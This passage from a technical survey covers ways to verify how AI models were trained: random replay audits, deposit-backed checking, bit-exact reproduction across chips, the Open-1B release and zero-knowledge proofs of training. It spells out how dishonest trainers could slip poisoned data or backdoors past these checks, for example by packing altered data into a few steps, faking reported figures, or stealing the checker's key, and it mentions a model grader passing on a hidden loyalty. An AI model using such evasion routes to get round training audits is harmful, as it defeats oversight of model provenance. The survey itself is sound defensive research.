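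A careful, dishonest provider can cause that third case on purpose, because it reports the figures itself. Xia and colleagues replaced the reported values at altered steps with smooth ones in a 200-step run of the larger model. None of the altered steps then reached the top group, and the guided method needed 92 draws where uniform sampling needed 74. The verifier can reject the run for the false figures, but only if it replays those steps. Guided sampling therefore helps mostly against an adversary who is careless or doesn't know the rule. The developer in the earlier example, who hides a thousand steps inside one, would report an ordinary update size for that step.

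A verifier who holds all the checkpoints could instead look for large jumps between them, as the original proof-of-learning check did, and would not have to trust any reported number. This requires little data for LoRA, but for a full model the developer would have to hand over terabytes.

### Checking while the run is going on

Liu and Sharma's system picks steps at random and replays them during the training run itself. A program on the trainer's machine fingerprints the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before each step, and the new state afterwards. It then computes a random number from a secret key and a hash of what it has recorded so far. The program uses this number to select about one step in a hundred, which it immediately recomputes.

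Nobody has to store checkpoints for the whole run, because the program keeps a temporary copy of the optimizer state and recovers the old weights by subtracting the update. The draws are independent, so the trainer never knows that the checks are over. An outside verifier can later examine the signed certificate with far less computing than the training required.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the system fingerprints a compressed version, called a sketch. For each weight matrix θ, it computes

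r = θQ

where Q is a fixed matrix with far fewer columns than θ, and then hashes r. Take a row of three weights and a Q with one column, (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Changing the first weight by 0.3 changes the sketch by 0.1. To leave the sketch unchanged, a cheat has to alter at least two weights so that the effects cancel, for example by adding 2 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. In general, if Q has l columns, a change to any row that leaves the sketch the same must involve at least l + 1 weights. A tiny edit therefore shows up, and one that hides from the sketch has to be spread out.

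When a step triggers no check, the sketch shows only that the step began with the weights the previous step produced. Showing that the step followed the declared program requires replaying it. The sketch also lets anyone with a released checkpoint find its place in the record.

The record also makes it possible to check whether the model trained on a particular passage. For every batch, the program stores a short hash of each sequence of L consecutive tokens, for a fixed L. Someone can hash the passage in the same way and search for matches. A match is evidence that the passage was in a declared batch. The lack of a match rules out use of the passage only if the replay checks rule out undeclared data. Exact matching would also miss a paraphrase.

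A trainer might hide data inside the update program, since a program that contained the whole training set would need no input. Liu and Sharma guard against this by recording the size and hash of the compiled program.

The system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent on a language model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two graphics chips. These are averages over 100 million tokens of training, not a complete pretraining run. With checks on 1 per cent of the training steps, the system almost always detected substituted, added and removed data in the amounts that earlier work had found were enough to poison a model.

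### Three assumptions behind the near-certain detection

Liu and Sharma spread the altered data uniformly over the run, which is the easiest case for the verifier. If an attacker plants 500 sequences at one per step, the formula gives a 99.3 per cent chance of detection. Putting the same 500 sequences into ten steps, with fifty in each, lowers the chance to 9.6 per cent, and putting them all into a single step lowers it to 1 per cent. Insiders and the leadership can choose which steps contain the planted data, but outsiders can't.

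The paper argues that an attacker can't repeat the run until the audit happens to miss the tampering, because the verifier counts every attempt and because success would take 100 complete training runs on average. That average is right for an attacker who altered about 459 steps, but an attacker who altered only one step would pass on the first attempt 99 times out of 100.

The sketch can miss some changes to the weights. On a checked step, the program compares the sketch, the optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight, so a change that doesn't affect the first two can be detected only if it alters that weight. In a model with 2 billion weights and a sketch 20 columns wide, the smallest change that could leave the sketch unchanged involves 21 weights, and the program would pick one of them about once in a hundred million checked steps. The proof therefore guarantees very little against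 a change designed this way, although such a small change may also have very little effect on the model. To test whether a useful change could go undetected, Liu and Sharma tried to alter the output of a 100-million-weight model on chosen texts while keeping it normal on others and leaving the sketch unchanged. Every attempt they report still changed the sketch, which is good evidence that this particular attack fails at that scale.

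The hardest assumption to accept is that the checking program remains intact on a machine the suspect controls. The program holds the secret key, decides which steps to check, and signs the results. A trainer who extracted the key could predict which steps would be checked or sign a false record. The program also runs in the same Python process as the trainer's code, so Liu and Sharma added checks for tampering with the functions it uses, a protection they describe as best-effort. They gave an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and eight hours to produce a false certificate that would pass verification, and it failed. They did not commission a professional security audit. Eight hours from one agent is weak evidence that the program would withstand a company that can spend months on the problem, though it may be enough for the research leaderboard the system was built for. They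 also describe a version that replaces the hidden program with a cryptographic proof, but the speeds they measured are not from that version.

Liu and Sharma also assume that a trainer can't hide information in the starting weights that a verifier would miss on inspection. This is reasonable for random weights generated from a fixed seed, but it fails when a fine-tuning run starts from a model that already has a backdoor, because nobody can find a backdoor by inspecting the weights.

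### Accepting small differences, and charging for cheating

ReplayAudit needs the verifier to use the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows different chips and goes back to a tolerance, which it applies to gradients instead of weights. Before the job starts, someone runs a short stretch of honest training on several kinds of hardware and records how much the gradients differ. The verifier later replays an interval, computes the gradient at its own result and at the provider's, and sorts the differences by size. It compares them with the honest differences at many points across the ranking, because a single overall distance could hide a large deviation in a few weights.

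Su and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knows the rule and pushes each update towards a chosen wrong answer as hard as the tolerance allows. They picked the 100 predictions that a 4-billion-weight model had got right by the narrowest margins. The attack changed 86 of them without a limit and none within the tolerance. When the test was instead the plain distance between weights, with 2,000 steps between checkpoints, the attack changed all 100.

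Longer intervals also save storage. In a projected run of a million steps that trains 25 million of the model's weights, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces the stored evidence from 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. Auditing 5 per cent of the intervals with a committee of five then adds 14.3 per cent to the computation. However, the finding that no attack succeeded applies only to intervals the committee audits, and a single altered interval has a 95 per cent chance of not being selected.

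OVIG makes up for this by requiring the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. Its designers set the deposit so that cheating is unprofitable on average. This works when the gain from cheating is a smaller computing bill. But the formula also includes the private value of a successful deviation. With a 5 per cent chance of detection and a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider, the reward and deposit together have to be about 21 times that value. If control over a widely used model were worth a billion dollars to somebody, the reward and deposit would have to total about 21 billion dollars. Su and colleagues also assume that most of the committee is honest and that the provider acts to maximize its expected payoff, though a provider that is a state or an ideologue may not.

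### What a passed audit establishes

According to Xia and colleagues, a passed audit shows only that the intervals the verifier checked are consistent with the sealed record. It doesn't establish that the entire training history is correct, how much computing the provider used, or how good the model is. The verifier has only the formula for drawing conclusions about the steps that nobody replayed. If the verifier audits 1 per cent of the steps, a run with 459 or more altered steps would fail at least 99 times out of 100, but a run with one altered step would fail only about 1 time in 100.

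Replaying more steps narrows this gap, and replaying all of them closes it if the comparison is exact. Even then, ReplayAudit explicitly does not cover harmful data that is declared in the record.

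## Bit-exact reproduction and independent retraining

Comparing weights bit for bit works only if an honest rerun produces identical weights. Two runs with the same code, data and random seed usually end with different weights, and preventing this requires controlling the arithmetic down to the order of individual additions.

### Where the differences come from

One cause is the order of additions, which changes how a sum rounds. In FP16, a 16-bit format common in AI work, the largest number is 65,504 and its nearest neighbour is 32 away. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give the example of a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

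- (a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1
- a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. The format can't represent that number, so the result rounds back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

The order varies between types of chip because they differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the same matrix multiplication differently on each (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*). The method can also change while the program runs. NVIDIA's cuDNN library, for example, chooses among several kernels (programs that carry out one operation on the chip) for the same task. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, counts this selection among the causes of irreproducible training.

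In large runs, each chip computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and the chips also add their gradients together over the network. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-1B* that the order of that sum in NVIDIA's communication library depends on how many chips take part and which algorithm the library selects for their wiring. When they added the same gradients on a single machine, the result matched the networked sum to about one part in a hundred billion, but not bit for bit.

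Chip generations also round differently. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) explains that the matrix units in NVIDIA's chips don't follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, because rounding after every addition would need expensive circuitry. Badash and colleagues worked out that the A100 and the newer H100 both add sixteen products to a running total, but in different ways. The A100 adds the first eight, rounds, and then adds the other eight, while the H100 adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit. Suppose the running total starts at zero, the first two products are 2^30 and −2^30, the ninth is 1, and the others are zero. On the A100, the two large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, so the answer is 1. The H100 aligns all the products to 2^30, which makes the 1 too small to register, so the answer is 0.

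Donaghy and colleagues list further causes. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on different hardware, and ordinary data loaders change the order of the training text when the number of chips changes.

### Repeating a run on the same kind of chip

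Reproducing a training run exactly is easiest when the verifier has the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. Standard frameworks have a deterministic mode that forces them to make the same choices on every run. Srivastava and colleagues used this mode on three types of NVIDIA chip. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical results, but each type produced a different model.

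Xia and colleagues rely on this kind of determinism in ReplayAudit. They measured how much time it adds to a step of LoRA fine-tuning, compared with the normal kernels:

| Sequence length (tokens) | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | +17.3% | +13.2% |
| 1,024 | +36.6% | +25.3% |
| 2,048 | +77.4% | +49.5% |

The slowdown from deterministic training grows steeply with the length of the text, and the measurements don't cover pretraining on a large cluster. All 2,100 steps the team replayed on models of 7 to 14 billion weights matched exactly. In these tests, the 7- and 8-billion-weight models also predicted unseen text as well as normally trained ones, to within 0.011 percentage points.

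Every later audit requires chips that match the ones the developer chose, which could exclude a regulator with older hardware.

### Matching a different kind of chip

Srivastava and colleagues had already tried to remove this condition in 2024 by recording how the trainer's chip rounded. The trainer computes at higher precision than the model uses, rounds after every layer, and logs whether each value went up or down. Suppose values are rounded to whole numbers, and the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 where the auditor's gets 2.5001. The trainer rounds to 2, and the auditor would normally round to 3. Because the log shows that the trainer rounded down, the auditor also rounds to 2.

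Copying every rounding direction would also cause errors. If the trainer's chip gets 1.9999 and the auditor's gets 2.0001, both normally round to 2, but an auditor who copied "up" would round 2.0001 to 3. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values near the halfway point.

With this log, three types of NVIDIA chip produced identical models, both when training a 23-million-weight image classifier from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The GPT-2 log took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor used fewer than one in ten million of its entries. At that rate, an 80,000-step run would produce a 1.6-terabyte log, even though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

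The log also lets a dishonest trainer choose among 2^n slightly different models when there are n borderline values. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, since every candidate still comes from the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) doubt that the differences between chips always stay within the extra digits. Their solution is RepOps, a library that adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products. RepOps adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order, but lets the chip compute different entries in parallel, which can't affect the result.

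This slows the chip down, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. For large matrices, it reports an overhead of under 30 per cent in one place, 30 to 60 per cent in another, and 60 to 70 per cent for one chip in the benchmarks. Training a language model with about a billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on the older, smaller T4. This version of RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one chip at a time.

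Both methods make the developer's own training slower. Badash and colleagues instead leave the developer's kernels unchanged and imitate the chip on an ordinary processor, so they only need to know which chip the developer used. NVIDIA doesn't document the matrix units in enough detail for this, so the team worked out their behaviour from test inputs. For example, to find out how many bits the running total keeps, they summed three products, 1, −1 and 2^−c, and raised c until the result was zero. On the A100 this pointed to 24 bits. Similar tests revealed the order of addition and the direction of rounding.

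The resulting simulator matched the chips on all 100,000 randomly generated multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. This is good evidence, but the test covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis estimate that a single sum of sixteen products in an 8-bit format has about 10^77 possible inputs. They also warn that designed tests find only the features somebody thought to test for. They therefore compared their simulators of eleven NVIDIA chips with the hardware on 10 million random inputs at a time, and refined the simulators until the results matched.

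Speed is the larger obstacle. The Hawkeye simulator takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a laptop-class processor. At that speed, I roughly estimate that a single training step of Open-1B, the billion-weight model discussed below, would take about seven months. The simulator also covers only matrix multiplication and has not yet been built into a complete model.

### Settling a disagreement

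If an auditor reruns the training and gets different weights, the developer will say that the auditor made a mistake, and a court or regulator can't train a third model to find out who is right. Arun and colleagues designed Verde to let a referee with little computing power settle this kind of dispute, in which two parties claim different results for the same job.

If both parties save a hash of their training state every 400 steps of an 8,000-step run, the referee can compare the two lists and find the first interval that starts from the same state but ends in different ones. Both parties rerun those 400 steps, saving a hash every 20, and the referee compares again. They then rerun the first 20-step interval where the hashes diverge, saving a hash after each step. This identifies the first step on which they disagree, and each party has recomputed only 420 steps, about 5 per cent of the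 run.

A training step is a long chain of operations, so the parties next hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in it. The referee looks for the first operation where their hashes differ. If one party used a wrong operation or an input that isn't in the committed data or checkpoint, the referee can tell without running any training. If both agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that single operation.

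Hawkeye could be useful here because 50 seconds is quick for checking one disputed multiplication, though slow for one training step among tens of thousands. The referee would then not need the chip the parties used for training.

Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one party is honest. If both return the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve, so the auditor must be independent of the developer. Someone also has to pay for the second run.

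### Open-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, released Open-1B, the fullest demonstration so far. It is a language model with 1.61 billion weights, pretrained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The release includes the pretraining data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for auditing the run. Gensyn also published a hash of the batches, weights, optimizer state and gradients for every step. Donaghy and colleagues say anyone can rerun any step on an NVIDIA graphics chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and should get the published hash.

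The run used 48 H100 chips in six machines, so the team had to make a single device reproduce the cluster's computation. They defined the training data as one fixed stream that depends on the seed and the list of files, not on the number of chips. They also fixed the order in which the cluster adds gradients, first within each machine by chip number and then between machines in a set pattern of pairs. The audit program simulates each of the 48 chips in turn and adds their gradients in the same order. The fixed order mattered even for averages, because some chips divide by a number where others multiply by its reciprocal, and the results can differ in the last bit.

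At the speed Gensyn measured, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about two and a half years to replay the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to certify a few steps each. If they covered every step, and the starting weights followed from the published seed, they would together have repeated the entire training. The hashes for unchecked steps are only the developer's claims, and the paper reports no outside audits. The team did make a partial check itself. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and each restart repeated some steps from an earlier checkpoint, so the team could compare the two sets of hashes.

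The slowdown was large:

| Setup | Tokens per second, one machine | Tokens per second, six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) | 42,100 | 217,500 |

Open-1B's setup was 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap is smaller on six machines partly because the cluster's slow network reduces ordinary PyTorch's speed by a larger fraction. These figures exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, which was 6.7 times slower than ordinary PyTorch.

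Because of the cost, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth of the tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and Open-1B is weaker. Its benchmark average is 25.4, against 31.9 for the pretrained OLMo model. It trails most on trivia questions (30.0 against 50.1) but does better on one set of science questions (36.2 against 26.1). The 8-bit arithmetic may also have contributed to the gap. The team chose it because reproducible 16-bit training was even slower. When they trained the same design on the same data with ordinary 16-bit PyTorch, the final loss differed from Open-1B's by about 0.2. They could make that comparison only because the order of the data was fixed.

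Donaghy and colleagues claim that the run reduces to a single hash which "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". This is close to right for a fully audited run, since the audit would expose undeclared data or an undeclared step anywhere in pretraining. The auditor would also know exactly which 332 million documents were available for training, but not what the model learned from them, so the paper's further claim that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present goes too far.

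Open-1B is also only a pretrained model, and nobody has yet published an equally complete record of post-training. To verify reinforcement learning, someone would have to reproduce every answer the model wrote during the run as well as every update.

### What a full rerun would cost

Frontier developers rarely publish the price of a run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, projected from past growth that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. With one billion as a round figure for an ordinary run, the overheads above give the following rough prices:

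| Arrangement | Developer pays | Verifier pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with no exact rerun possible | $1 billion | – |
| Deterministic kernels, full rerun on the same type of chip | $1.1–1.8 billion | $1.1–1.8 billion |
| Deterministic kernels, random 1% of steps | $1.1–1.8 billion | $11–18 million |
| RepOps at Open-1B's slowdown, full rerun | $5.2 billion | $5.2 billion |

The lower overheads come from LoRA fine-tuning and the higher one from a cluster of 48 chips. Nobody has published a measurement for a run on tens of thousands of chips. The burden on the developer matters as much as the burden on the verifier. A developer has to accept the slowdown before training begins, because nobody can make an ordinary run bit-exact afterwards. It would probably resist a fivefold slowdown, but might accept one of 13 per cent if a customer or a law required it. A full rerun is too expensive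 for any nonprofit auditor, though a large government could afford one occasionally.

### Rerunning the recipe and retraining independently

In bit-exact reproduction, a verifier reruns training with the developer's data, code and seed and expects to get the developer's weights. In independent retraining, the verifier gathers the data or writes the code afresh. This produces different weights, so the verifier can compare only how the two models behave. The Open Source AI Definition of October 2024, as Hatta describes it, asks for enough information about the data that a skilled person could build a "substantially equivalent" system. This standard allows independent retraining but doesn't let anyone check where a particular set of weights came from.

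Hatta wants AI to adopt the stricter practice of reproducible builds from ordinary software, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets exactly the same program. This practice has a known weakness. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how to hide a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns source code into a program a machine can run. His altered compiler added a secret password when it compiled the Unix login program, and added both alterations again when it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code, and anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source with the existing compiler would still reproduce the backdoor, bit for bit.

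A verifier of Open-1B who runs Gensyn's audit program is in a similar position, because the program depends on RepOps, a library the paper calls proprietary. If RepOps tampered with the weights in the same way on every machine, every audit would pass. During Open-1B's development, a component of this kind had an accidental fault. An early 8-bit version of one routine returned zero gradients for part of the model, and the team noticed only when other gradients began to grow. A replay with the same routine would have repeated the error and matched the original run.

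David A. Wheeler developed a defence against Thompson's attack, which he set out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). It uses a second compiler that has nothing to do with the suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The resulting program differs in its bits from the suspect compiler but should behave as the source code says.
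2. Use that program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If compilation is deterministic and the suspect compiler came from its source code, the two match. A hidden alteration makes them differ, unless the second compiler carries the same alteration.

In training, an independent implementation of the arithmetic plays the role of the second compiler. Someone would write a library that follows the same published rules for order and rounding, or simulate the chips as Hawkeye does, and replay the run. A match would make it very unlikely that the developer's library or chips had added anything. Replaying one step in a thousand is practical and would probably have exposed the faulty gradient routine.

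The analogy fails for poisoned data. Thompson's source code was clean and the harm came from the compiler, whereas a poisoner puts the harm into the training data, which are part of the source. A faithful rerun on any hardware reproduces the poison. Wheeler's method leaves people to read the source code and judge whether it is safe. Programmers can do that for a compiler, with effort, but no one can read hundreds of billions of tokens, and a planted example may look harmless even to someone who reads it.

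It also fails when an earlier model helped make the data by filtering documents, writing examples or grading answers. This is close to Thompson's compiler compiling itself, since a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on through its grades. Wheeler's remedy would be to replace the grader with an unrelated one. But two correct compilers turn the same source code into programs that behave alike, and no such standard of correctness exists for graders. An unrelated grader would score some answers differently, which would change the training and the final weights even if both graders were honest.

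A verifier can still compare the two models' behaviour. Suppose it trains a model on independently gathered data and finds that the developer's model praises one politician while its own does not. The cause must lie in the developer's data or recipe, but it may be an innocent difference, such as the choice of newspapers. If the behaviour appears only after a secret trigger, the two models will look alike until someone happens to try the trigger. Changing one ingredient at a time is more informative. A verifier with the developer's data could repeat the fine-tuning without one supplier's conversations, and several repetitions would show whether a change in behaviour exceeds the normal variation between runs. Each repetition requires a full fine-tuning run, which is feasible only because fine-tuning usually takes relatively little compute.

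Separately gathered datasets may also overlap, because most developers collect text from the same public web. The malicious text that Pliny the Liberator put into public code repositories was available to every developer who copied those repositories, not just DeepSeek. If a verifier's data contained the same text, the verifier's model could pick up the same flaw, and comparing the two models would not reveal it.

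## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier who repeats all or part of a training run needs the developer's data and weights and has to redo some of the computing. A zero-knowledge proof removes both requirements. It is a cryptographic method that lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a specified training algorithm, run on the committed data from the committed starting weights, produces the committed final weights. The verifier receives the commitments and the proof, but not the data or the weights.

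*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the public input, which both sides know, from the witness, which only the prover knows. For training, the commitments and the algorithm are usually public, and the witness consists of the data, the weights and every intermediate number. Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than making one, so a customer or a small agency could do it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cautions that people in the cryptocurrency business often say "zero-knowledge" when they only mean that a proof is short, though a short proof doesn't necessarily hide anything.

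A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step of the training computation, whereas a random replay audit checks only a sample. A false statement then passes only with negligible probability, unless somebody breaks the cryptography. The difficulty is that the developer needs a lot of computing to make the proof.

### One training step as equations

Most of these proof systems handle only additions and multiplications of whole numbers, modulo a large prime. The developer therefore has to rewrite training as a list of equations of that kind, known as constraints. Take a model with one weight that predicts y as wx, with the loss ½(wx − y)². Let w be 3, the training example x = 2 and y = 5, and the learning rate ½. One step then gives four constraints:

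- forward pass: p = w·x, or 6 = 3·2
- backward pass: e = p − y, or 1 = 6 − 5
- backward pass: g = e·x, or 2 = 1·2
- update: 2w′ = 2w − g, or 4 = 6 − 2

The new weight w′ is 2. (The last equation is doubled to avoid a fraction.) If the developer claims that w′ is 7, no values of p, e and g satisfy all four equations. Further constraints recompute the hashes that link w, x, y and w′ to the commitments, so the developer can't solve the equations with a different example.

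Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For each step, they prove that the batch belongs to the committed dataset and that the forward pass through the frozen and added weights, the gradients for the added weights, and the update were computed correctly. The witness also includes the optimizer state, so a trainer can't quietly reset it or change the learning rate. When they deliberately altered the learning rate and another setting, the proofs failed.

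### Matrix products, rounding and nonlinear functions

Most of the computation in language models goes to multiplying large matrices, and a verifier can check these products with little work. To test whether AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer claims that C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), Br is (17, 23), and both A(Br) and Cr are (63, 143). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail.

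This test is called Freivalds' algorithm. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product takes 69 billion. Proof systems for language models often use a related technique, sumcheck, which turns a claim about a table of numbers into a claim about a single number.

Rounding is harder to prove. Training uses fractions, which the developer has to convert to whole numbers at a fixed scale. At a scale of 100, 1.23 becomes 123 and 4.56 becomes 456. Their product, 56,088, is at a scale of 10,000, so the developer has to divide it by 100 and round to 561 before the next operation. Division with rounding isn't an addition or a multiplication, so the proof uses the equation 56,088 = 561·100 − 12 and must also establish that the remainder, −12, lies between −50 and 49. Without that range check, the developer could claim 500 with a remainder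 of 6,088. The proof needs a check like this for a very large number of intermediate values.

Nonlinear functions are harder to prove because a few additions and multiplications can't express them. Softmax, which turns a model's attention scores into proportions that add up to one, needs an exponential for every pair of tokens in every attention head. With 512 tokens and 32 heads, that is 8.4 million exponentials per layer. Proof systems replace such functions with lookup tables and prove that each input and output appear together in the table. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves forward passes only. On models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time, and the main matrix products took 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59.

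Training also needs the backward pass, and AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides by a square root for every weight it updates. Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by approximating, but lose some accuracy. At their default settings, the fine-tuned model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, was about 2 per cent higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Halving the permitted softmax error raised the proving time per step from 16.8 to 18.7 seconds, and doubling the text length raised it to 40 seconds.

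Because of these approximations, the scheme must also tolerate small errors, which is what weakened replay. An updated weight passes if it lies within a stated distance of the exact result, so a trainer could in principle push every step towards the same edge of that range. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 design paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, raises a more basic objection. Graphics chips train in floating-point arithmetic, so a proof in whole numbers verifies a different computation from the one that produced the model.

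### Joining the proofs of successive steps

Each step's proof contains hashes of the model before and after the step, which link the proofs together much as ReplayAudit links its records. If the developer has kept the numbers each proof needs, it can prove many steps in parallel and then combine the results.

The developer combines the step proofs by recursion. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can make a new proof that it checked two proofs, that both were valid, and that the steps they cover join up. Repeating this turns 10,000 proofs into 5,000, then 2,500, and eventually one. Akgül and colleagues combined 10,000 step proofs in 8.7 minutes on four graphics chips. A single step's proof was 220 kilobytes, while the final proof for a whole run was 4.1 megabytes and took 0.18 seconds to check on a laptop. Making the 10,000 step proofs would take about 47 hours at 16.8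 seconds each.

The system can also prove facts about data that stay private. Each committed example carries labels for its source, licence and subject, and the proof can establish, for example, that the run used at most 600 medical examples per pass. This is useful for licensing rules, but the trainer supplies the labels. If the trainer labels a conversation written to favour its founder as general, the proof counts it as a general example. Hiding the data also prevents the auditor from reading the conversation, whereas in a replay with disclosed batches the auditor could read it and might notice the bias.

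The proof also takes the starting weights as given, so a backdoor already in them could survive even if the proof is valid, as with Liu and Sharma's certificate.

### The scale these proofs have reached

Early work covered tiny models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple classifier, with about 1,000 weights. Sun and Zhang's zkDL covered image networks with tens of millions of weights. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built Kaizen, which proves full training steps, including the backward pass, for an image network with 10.1 million weights. VeriLoRA (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved single LoRA steps for language models of up to 13 billion weights. The figures below for Garg and Abbaszadeh come from Liang and colleagues' comparison, and the VeriLoRA figure comes from Peigné-Lefebvre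 and colleagues.

| Work | Subject of the proof | Weights in the model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training a logistic regression | about 1,000 | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for the commitment |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One step of an image network | 10.1 million | 882 s, plus 218 s for the commitment |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step | not stated | 17–31 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 13 billion, nearly all frozen | about 250 s |
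| Liang and colleagues | One evaluation of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 s |

Proof sizes fell along the way, from 350 megabytes for Garg's logistic regression to 1.63 megabytes for a step of Kaizen.

The times reported by Akgül and colleagues deserve less weight than the others. They list the ranks, batch size and text length for their fine-tuning set-up but do not name the base model, and the paper includes a long digression on Wi-Fi sensing. In a worked example, they put a step at a few million constraints. Their standard batch has 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, so a few million constraints would be only a few dozen per token, although a single layer of a language model computes thousands of numbers for each token.

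At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a run of a million steps would take 250 million seconds, or about eight years, on one chip. A thousand chips in parallel would need about three days. These figures are for LoRA steps, which are much smaller than pretraining steps. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, while pretraining updates all 16.8 million. Pretraining also uses far larger batches, and every token adds activations that the proof has to cover.

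Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in a report on verifying international AI agreements that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, estimate that a zero-knowledge proof of training takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training run itself. At that ratio, proving a billion-dollar run would cost 500 trillion dollars, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Faster chips and better proof systems would help, but the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

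### Proving how the finished model behaves

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving training out of the proof. Peng and colleagues' survey would class zkLLMPoT as verifiable testing, which proves a score, whereas verifiable training would prove how the weights were produced.

The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the loss on a kind of text, and a range of acceptable values. The auditor reveals the test sequences only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't train the model to pass. The developer then proves what score the committed model gets on those sequences. The same method can prove how a model scores on prompts it should refuse, or the gap between its losses on two groups' texts. Proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the proof is 17 to 20 mebibytes and the auditor can check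 it in less than half a second.

Liang and colleagues estimated the published times by timing individual operations on made-up inputs, interpolating the times for some nonlinear operations, and adding up the results. They did not time a complete proof. Each estimate covers one sequence of 512 tokens. At 131 seconds per sequence, testing a 13-billion-weight model on 10,000 such sequences would occupy one chip for about 15 days. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the model customers use.

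A score on secret test prompts is still useful to a verifier worried about hidden values, because the developer can't swap in a cleaner model for the test without breaking the commitment. The score will not expose a backdoor unless the prompts happen to include the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

### Random challenges on the chips' own arithmetic

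Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the 5 × 10⁵ figure reflects how earlier systems work, not a basic limit. They propose proving the floating-point computations the chips actually performed during training, but only at randomly chosen places.

A complete proof takes even more computation when training uses floating-point numbers instead of whole numbers. The random-vector check above would reject honestly computed results, because A(Br) and Cr add their terms in different orders and round differently. The proof has to repeat each multiplication and addition with the chip's own rounding, at about 90 constraints per operation. The paper assumes that one graphics chip can prove about a million constraints per second. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights, involves roughly 2 × 10²⁵ such operations. Proving all of them would take about 5 × 10¹⁷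 chip-hours, some 50 billion times the 10 million or so that the paper allows for the training, so the design relies on sampling to reduce the work.

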